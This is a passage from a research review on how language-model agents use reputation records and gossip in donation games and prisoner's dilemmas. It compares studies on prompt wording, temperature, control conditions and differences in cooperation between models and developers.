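A prompt that mentions reputation may lead a model to cooperate even if the model ignores the record. ALIGN's gossip prompt could have this effect because it warns donors of a report. The prompt without gossip could encourage refusal, because it assures donors that nobody else will observe their action and that no message will follow. Comparing the two may therefore overstate the effect of gossip. A neutral baseline would leave out both the warning and the assurance.

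With gossip, donors running the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 helped every time, even in the first encounter, when the log was empty; without gossip, they never helped. The log's contents cannot explain the difference in the first encounter, so it must come from the donors' expectation of a report or from the wording that announces it. Because no donor refused when there was gossip, there were also no real defectors to identify in later encounters.

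The same check is possible for the other models, but it would be weak, since each has only one first encounter per run.

The prompt's wording alone probably does not explain why some models refused to help when cooperation was not in their interest. The prompt included the same warning when agents knew the game would end after 36 rounds, yet six of the eight models almost never helped. It also included the warning when the discount factor was 0.1, and DeepSeek's reasoning version refused every time.

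GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, still helped in 96% of its decisions with a known last round. In the two-way game with a known ending, gossip raised its cooperation from 23% to 84%, although self-interested agents that reasoned correctly would all refuse to cooperate. It may have responded to the wording, or it may tend to protect and reward good reputations whatever the payoffs.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, separated the effect of seeing an opponent's record from the effect of having one's own choice recorded. They had five small open models play single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against strangers. The prompt included the stranger's public score, from −5 to 5, and a short history that matched it. In half the trials, they also told the agent that future opponents would see its choice on its record. In the other half, they promised it anonymity.

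| Measure | Three reasoning models | Two instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with no information about the partner | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners compared with low-scoring ones | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Extra cooperation when the choice was public | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The partner's score mattered far more than being on record. The opposite happened with DeepSeek's reasoning version in ALIGN, where the prospect of a report was enough to change its behaviour. One likely reason is that each trial here lasted a single round, so a good record could not benefit the agent later. A self-interested agent would then defect whatever the partner's score, so the models' response to the score suggests that they were rewarding good reputations rather than calculating their own gain.

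The two groups differed by 0.40 even without information about the partner, so the model had about as large an effect as the partner's score. But one group contains only three models and the other only two, and the models also differ in ways other than reasoning.

Jung and colleagues also showed that one sentence can change how a model uses its history. They reminded models that the best choice in a single round may not produce the highest total. In 30-round games, the reminder raised the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and with exploitative ones from 0.53 to 0.80. It did not help Llama-3.1-8B. The reminder contained no new information about the game or the partner, so the wording of a prompt that introduces a record could have a similar effect.

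### Whether models already know the games

Models' training data probably includes a lot about the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Vallinder and Hughes warn that how often a game appears in training data may differ between models. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this exposure is one reason their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, though they also note that the game is simple.

If familiarity makes a model more cooperative by the same amount with and without a record, it doesn't bias the estimate of the record's effect, though it can still widen the differences between models. The estimate can be biased when a model has learned the usual result, that players cooperate when reputations are public and defect when players are anonymous. The model could then reproduce this pattern without working out whether cooperation would increase its payoff.

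In ALIGN, DeepSeek's reasoning version helped 0% of the time when the discount factor was 0.1, 80% when it was 0.5 and 100% when it was 0.99. The model may have been applying a condition it had learned from game theory. That would still be a real response to the record, but it might not carry over to a situation that looks nothing like a textbook game.

ALIGN's prompts call one game a donation game and the other a prisoner's dilemma. These names might partly explain why LLaMA 4 Maverick and GPT-4o Mini behaved so differently in the two games. However, the games also had different numbers of agents and rounds, and in one of them both agents acted at once. Running a single game under several names and cover stories, with unusual payoffs, would test the effect of familiarity more directly.

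### Few runs at temperature 0

Zhu and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks its likeliest next word. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it can turn a slight preference into a fixed choice. If a model chooses between two words, and Δ is how much higher it scores the first, the probability of the first at temperature T is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/T)).

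Suppose gossip moves Δ for "cooperate" from −0.2 to 0.2. The probability of cooperating then rises from 45% to 55% at a temperature of 1, but from 0% to 100% at temperature 0. The real relation is less simple because ALIGN's agents write a justification before they choose, but some of the changes from 0.00 to nearly 1.00 could reflect smaller shifts in the models' tendencies.

A standard error of 0.00 also overstates the precision of the result. Decisions within a run influence one another, so the number of runs matters more than the number of decisions. If a population cooperates in some runs and not in others, the true share of runs with cooperation could be as high as 45% (95% upper limit) even when five runs show none.

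The standard errors also don't include the effect of wording. LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation rate of 0.94 has a standard error of 0.03, yet removing the explanation of equilibrium from the prompt lowered the rate by 0.36. Repeating each condition with several wordings of the prompt and at more than one temperature would give a better idea of the uncertainty.

The gains in ALIGN are still probably not all due to chance. The reasoning version of DeepSeek cooperated fully in every run with gossip and never cooperated in the runs without it.

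### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is a condition without any history. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) describes one in which agents choose using only the current state, and compares it with prompts that list recent encounters with each neighbour. Liu and colleagues included such a condition for seven models in four games. The results concern direct reciprocity, but they show why one comparison is not enough:

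| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0% | 73% | 75% | 4% |
| Llama-4-Scout, traveler's dilemma | 35% | 0.4% | 99% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, traveler's dilemma | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, one round of history raised cooperation by 52 percentage points, while 80 rounds lowered it by 27. An experimenter who tested only one length could therefore draw opposite conclusions about the effect of history, depending on the length chosen.

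The model's effect changed just as much with the length of the history. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rates of the most and least cooperative of the seven models differed by 79 percentage points with no history, 8 points with two rounds of history and 79 points again with 80 rounds.

Removing the history changes several things at once, including the length of the prompt and any hint that reputations matter. Further versions would separate these:

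| Version | Prompt announces a report on the donor | What the donor reads about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral baseline | No | Nothing |
| Announcement only | Yes | Nothing |
| Irrelevant text | Yes | Unrelated text as long as the record |
| Shuffled records | Yes | Another agent's record under the partner's name |
| True records | Yes | The partner's own record |
| False records | Yes | The partner's record with each action reversed |

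The difference between the first two versions measures the combined effect of expecting a report and of the wording that announces it. The version with irrelevant text tests whether a longer prompt matters by itself. Shuffled records preserve the amount of helping and the tone of the reports, but they no longer describe the partner. If donors help as often with these as with true records, they are probably responding to the general level of cooperation rather than to their partner's conduct. With false records, donors that follow the text should favour partners that refused to help. If they don't, they may be using other clues, such as the partner's holdings.

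These versions would work best on single decisions at first. An experimenter could save the log of a finished game and give every model the same decision under each version. All the models would then read the same reports, and one model's early refusals could not affect what it reads later. Whole games would then show how these responses combine when agents react to one another.

The invented histories that Liu and colleagues used, described earlier, are one control of this kind. Setting the trust-game results beside those for a two-round window shows what the invented rounds added:

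| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 2 real and 78 invented rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |

All three models cooperated more when given the invented history than when given a short real one. The false rounds seem to have done more than hide old defections, since leaving those out would have produced results closer to the first column. But every invented round showed both players cooperating, so the test cannot separate trust in a particular partner from a tendency to continue whatever pattern fills the prompt. Shuffling the records in a game with changing partners could separate the two.

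## Why models given the same record behave differently

Whether a model helps depends on its initial attitude to strangers, how much the record changes that attitude, how much value it places on its own reputation, and which past actions it counts as good. Models differ on all four, so the same record can lead to very different behaviour.

### Strangers with no record

When a game starts, nobody has a record, and the first choices determine what later donors read. Zhu and colleagues quote two donors from the same donation game. One, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, refused to help because there was no history and it saw no way for others to reward or punish it later. But its prompt had said that the recipient would publish a report. The other, running on the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1, helped because it expected a bad reputation to cost it 5 units whenever it was a recipient.

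Newer models also differ widely in how often they cooperate in the first round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven companies play 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in at least 99% of first rounds, Gemini 3 Pro in 87% and GPT-5 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, in under 3%. The models usually faced the same partner for ten rounds, so cooperating in the first round was partly a way to encourage the partner to cooperate later.

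The single-round test by Jung and colleagues, described in the previous section, removed that motive. When the models were given no information about the stranger, the three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, cooperated 60% of the time. The two instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly, cooperated 20% of the time.

This gap rests on only 10 of the 1,010 trials, the ones that left out the stranger's reputation. If every model answered all ten, the reasoning models cooperated in 18 of 30 decisions and the others in 4 of 20. The 95% confidence intervals, 42% to 75% and 8% to 42%, almost overlap, and they are calculated as if repeated answers to the same prompt were independent.

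ALIGN's results also point the other way, since without gossip its four reasoning models never helped, while its four chat models helped 11% of the time on average. ALIGN's prompts describe the agents as self-interested and rational, whereas Jung and colleagues ask in their basic prompt for choices "that seem reasonable to you", which may allow more kindness. CoopEval's models cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had just cooperated, so a missing record does not always count against a partner.

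### How much a reputation changes the choice

In the same test, the reasoning models also responded more strongly to the stranger's score. The reputation gradient is the cooperation rate towards strangers with scores of 3 to 5 minus the rate towards those with scores of −5 to −3. It averaged 0.532 for the reasoning models and 0.372 for the instruction-tuned models.

Models did not always cooperate more with higher-scoring partners. When Jung and colleagues promised anonymity, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4. The researchers suggest that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners, but the difference was small and could be due to chance.

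Averages for such small groups can also hide large differences. In 30-round games, Jung and colleagues compared each model's cooperation with generous and exploitative partners. Among the reasoning models, the gap was 0.53 for Qwen3-8B and 0.33 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1, but only 0.02 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Olmo's result was close to those of the instruction-tuned Gemma (0.07) and Llama (−0.12).

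The models split in a similar way when they were grouped with cooperators. Jung and colleagues formed groups of five copies of the same model and told two of them to keep cooperating. The agents could read what past partners had done but not who they were. The other three copies cooperated more with Qwen (14 percentage points) and DeepSeek (12 points), hardly changed with Olmo (1 point), and cooperated less with Llama (12 points) and Gemma (9 points).

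Models that respond about equally steeply can still reach different levels of cooperation, because cooperation also depends on how often they forgive. Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. The last column of the table applies the formula from the previous section, x = d/(1 − g + d), to a population of copies. This assumes that a model would respond to a stranger's last action as it did to its partner's.

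| Model | After cooperation (g) | After defection (d) | Long-run cooperation among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash respond almost equally strongly to a partner's record, with gaps of 88 and 83 points between how often they help cooperators and defectors. But Gemini almost never forgives, so each lapse tends to cause another, and nothing restarts cooperation. Copies of Gemini would end up cooperating with each other less than copies of Llama would, even though Llama helps defectors more often than cooperators.

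The last column illustrates this mechanism and does not predict how the models would behave with real records, because a record usually covers more than one action and cooperation takes time to decay. If everyone cooperated at first, the cooperation rate after ten rounds would still be 56% among Claude's copies and 18% among Gemini's.

### Whether a reputation pays

A model may also help because it has worked out that a good reputation is worth what it gives up by helping. Zhu and colleagues varied how much a good reputation was worth and tested four chat models and four reasoning models. They also ran DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning on and off. The table gives average cooperation rates in the donation game. Self-interested agents would refuse to help under the conditions in the first three rows.

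| Condition | Four chat models | Four reasoning models | DeepSeek, reasoning off | DeepSeek, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless game, no gossip | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Known last round, gossip | 38% | Under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Endless game, gossip, discount factor 0.1 | 50% | 14% | 27% | 0% |
| Endless game, gossip, discount factor 0.5 | 63% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Endless game, gossip, discount factor 0.99 | 87% | 85% | 94% | 100% |

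Reasoning models and chat models look the same in the most favourable condition. When a reputation can't bring any benefit, the reasoning models mostly stop helping, while some chat models continue. An experiment that tested only the condition in the last row would miss this difference.

Whether a model is a chat model or a reasoning model explains only part of the difference in behavior. With a known last round, GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick were the only chat models that cooperated. The other two never did, and neither did most of the reasoning models.

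The reasoning group is also mixed. It includes Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, whose full names end in "Instruct", the usual label for instruction-tuned models. Kimi-K2 produced most of the group's cooperation at a discount factor of 0.1, where it helped 52% of the time. The other two models, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning on, follow the theory much more closely. They helped in at most 1% of decisions in each of the first three rows, and in 89% and 99% on average in the last two.

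DeepSeek provides the cleanest comparison because only the reasoning setting changes. Turning reasoning on made little difference in the donation game, except at a discount factor of 0.1, where cooperation fell from 27% (with a standard error of 13 points) to 0%. Reasoning mattered more in other games with gossip. In the two-way donation game, it raised cooperation from 68% to 100%. In the market, it raised the share of sellers' choices that were high quality from 71% to 99%, and the share of buyers' orders that were for the more expensive customised product from 46% to 95%.

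### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that the reasoning model o1-mini contributed less than half as much as GPT-4o in a public goods game. Zhu and colleagues present their results as a correction to the paper's conclusion, arguing that reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives rather than less cooperative.

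The two findings are compatible. Players in the public goods game could not build individual reputations, and the models rarely punished free riders. A self-interested model therefore had little reason to contribute, much like ALIGN's agents when there was no gossip.

Reasoning can also go wrong by looking only one round ahead. Jung and colleagues print Qwen3-8B's working from a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns

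5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1.

The second figure is always larger, so Qwen chose to defect. Its arithmetic is correct for a single round, but it treats p as fixed, even though defecting now may make the partner less likely to cooperate later. The reminder about total scores, described in the previous section, helped Qwen, probably because it addressed this mistake.

Some models need less prompting to cooperate. When Zhu and colleagues removed the explanation of equilibrium from the prompt in ALIGN, o4-mini and DeepSeek with reasoning on still helped every time. Kimi-K2's cooperation fell from 73% to 46%, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be chance.

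Reasoning hardly changed cooperation rates in Affonso's games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% to 40% of the time with or without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. The effect of reasoning on cooperation therefore depends on the model, the game and whether the reasoning covers what happens after the current round.

Affonso's prompts told the models how many rounds there would be, so the results show how newer models handle a known ending. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

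Gemini's pattern makes sense against some of the partners it faced. Affonso tested the larger models only against programmed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, while cooperating throughout earns 30. Defecting throughout earns only 14, so refusing from the start, as ALIGN's reasoning models did when they knew which round was last, would be a poor choice here.

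Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, since their explanations mention fairness even in the last round, but acknowledges that the models may not have reasoned about the ending. Either way, a record of Gemini 3 Pro's first nine rounds would not reliably predict its behavior in the tenth.

### How models judge an action

Agents that see the same refusal may disagree about whether it was wrong. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* tested this with 21 models and 43,200 short descriptions of a donor helping or refusing to help a recipient. Each prompt told the model its supposed earlier opinion of the recipient and asked it to rate the donor as good or bad. The descriptions varied the people's names and the kind of help, such as money or food.

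The researchers calculated how often each model approved of the donor in four cases: helping or refusing a good recipient, and helping or refusing a bad one. These four probabilities describe the model's assessment rule, which can fall between the textbook rules because a model may approve of the same action in some stories and not in others.

Every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients but differed on whether a donor could refuse them and stay good, which places these models between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger versions tended to be closer to simple standing, taking more account of whom the donor had refused.

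The researchers then simulated a population of 100 people who judged one another by these rules. Each person always helped, never helped, or helped only those with good reputations, and people tended to copy strategies that earned more. Receiving help was worth five times what the helper gave up. The table gives the approximate level of cooperation when everyone agreed on each person's reputation.

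| Assessment rule | Simulated cooperation | Models nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Simple standing | 75% | Newer versions in several families |
| Image scoring | 51% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Shunning | 24% | Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, which fall between shunning and image scoring |

A small departure from a good rule can greatly reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's judgements of bad recipients were close to simple standing, but it sometimes approved of donors who had refused good recipients. Its rule produced little cooperation in the simulation, because donors could refuse to help and still keep a good reputation.

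The models ranked differently when people formed private opinions. Llama 3.3 70B's rule then produced almost no cooperation, as the theory of stern judging suggests, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's still produced a moderate amount. A model's judgement that helps a population with one shared list of reputations could therefore harm one whose agents keep private notes.

Prompts could also change the rule a model used. The models tested moved towards image scoring when the researchers told them that their ratings could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. With shared reputations, that rule produced less cooperation than simple standing, so an instruction to promote cooperation could reduce it. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B changed a lot in response to added instructions, while Qwen 2.5 7B changed little.

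Nearly all the models also gave somewhat different ratings depending on the gender and cultural background that the names suggested, though the setting of the story had a larger effect than the names. In a donor game, agents with different names could therefore receive different reputations for the same action.

These models were judging people in stories, however, and had nothing at stake, so their judgements may not match what they do as players. Llama 3.3 70B approved of helping good recipients and refusing bad ones, but in Affonso's games it cooperated less with partners that had cooperated than with those that had defected. A direct test would have the same model rate a partner and then decide whether to help it.

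The judgements that ALIGN's agents wrote while playing also differed by model. When a donor refused to help, the reasoning models mostly wrote criticism, while the chat models mostly wrote neutral comments. The difference was much smaller in the two-way game, where 43% of the reasoning models' reports of defection had a negative tone, compared with 38% of the chat models'. Populations running on different models could therefore create different records of the same conduct.

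### Whether the differences belong to companies

Affonso argues that a model's developer predicts cooperation better than the model's size, generation or use of reasoning does. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Company | Models, from older to newer | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
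| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Nano | 15.1%, 1.5% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning | 39% to 40% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet and Opus, versions 4.5 and 4.6 | 69.0% to 71.5% |

Affonso reports that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations. That comparison starts with a Mini model and ends with a smaller Nano model, so the drop could reflect size as well as generation. Among the Mini models alone, cooperation still fell by 44 percentage points. But GPT-5.4, a larger and newer model, cooperated 48.4% of the time, so the decline does not hold for all of OpenAI's models.

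Affonso also warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would see its agent defect 33 times as often. But defection in the table rises from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double.

A model's partners also influence these rates. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another and programmed strategies. The other nine, including GPT-5.4 and the four Sonnet and Opus models, played only the programmed strategies, and only once in each combination of game and opponent. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more often when its partners do. Based on its conditional rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate 72% of the time with partners that cooperated 76% of the time, but only 40% of the time with partners that cooperated 40% of the time. The difference in partners could explain much of the 30-point gap between Haiku and the larger Claude models, which Affonso links to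 capability.

The trends among OpenAI's small models and Google's Flash models do not have this problem, because these models all played the same pool of opponents. These trends are good evidence that cooperation can change greatly between versions, and in opposite directions at different companies.

These results also weaken the case that a company's models share a lasting character. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, so knowing which company made a model does little to predict its behavior. When Affonso compared the wording of the models' explanations, models from different companies were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same company. Without Anthropic's models, the ratio dropped to 1.0, meaning that models from the same company were no more alike than models from different companies. The Claude models were all versions 4.5 and 4.6, so their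 similarity does not show that Anthropic's models stay the same across generations.

Two evolutionary studies from 2026 tested some newer models. In one, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and turn them into computer programs. In simulated populations of 12 agents, the more successful of these attitudes spread until one took over.

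GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative result. When it had revised its own strategies and the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative attitude took over in 70% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the least cooperative result, with aggressive strategies taking over in 77% of runs, but those runs started with eight aggressive agents out of twelve and reversed 10% of all moves at random. With the plainest prompt, equal starting numbers and no random errors, aggressive strategies took over in only 2% of runs for each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

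Zúñiga Bolívar found that the company that made a model was the strongest correlate of the outcome, but cautions against treating it as the cause. Each model converted its own strategies into programs, so differences in coding ability could look like differences in cooperation. The two Google models also differed from each other, in some comparisons more than models from different companies did.

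*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* used a similar method for games with up to 256 players. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies that put either the group or the player first. Some models' populations did much better than others'. But when agents imitated more successful ones, selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups, and could do so even from a cooperative start.

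In most of the games in these three studies, players have no record of how a partner treated third parties. They usually face the same partner repeatedly, or see only how many others cooperated in the previous round. The results show how models differ in cooperation generally, but a model that reciprocates well with a familiar partner may still ignore a stranger's reputation.

### The 2024 ranking and newer models

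In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o last. These models are now old, and the ranking may partly reflect how newcomers rewrote the strategies they inherited and, in the version with punishment, Gemini's readiness to punish.

The ranking of models by cooperation varies across later studies. Zúñiga Bolívar found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of four newer models. In Affonso's games, the order among larger recent models was the same as in 2024, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 71.5%, Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2% and GPT-5.4 at 48.4%. But among the smaller models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated six times as often as Gemini 2.0 Flash, while GPT-5 Mini cooperated far less often than Gemini 3 Flash.

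Several studies have tested models newer than the original three in games with reputations. Zhu and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, Ren and colleagues added Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 Plus, and Ellawela used GPT-5.1. CoopEval included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The newest models in Affonso's games were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those games mostly did not test how a model treats a stranger with a record. Behavior changed considerably between earlier versions, so it is unsafe to assume that models released since these studies will behave like their predecessors.
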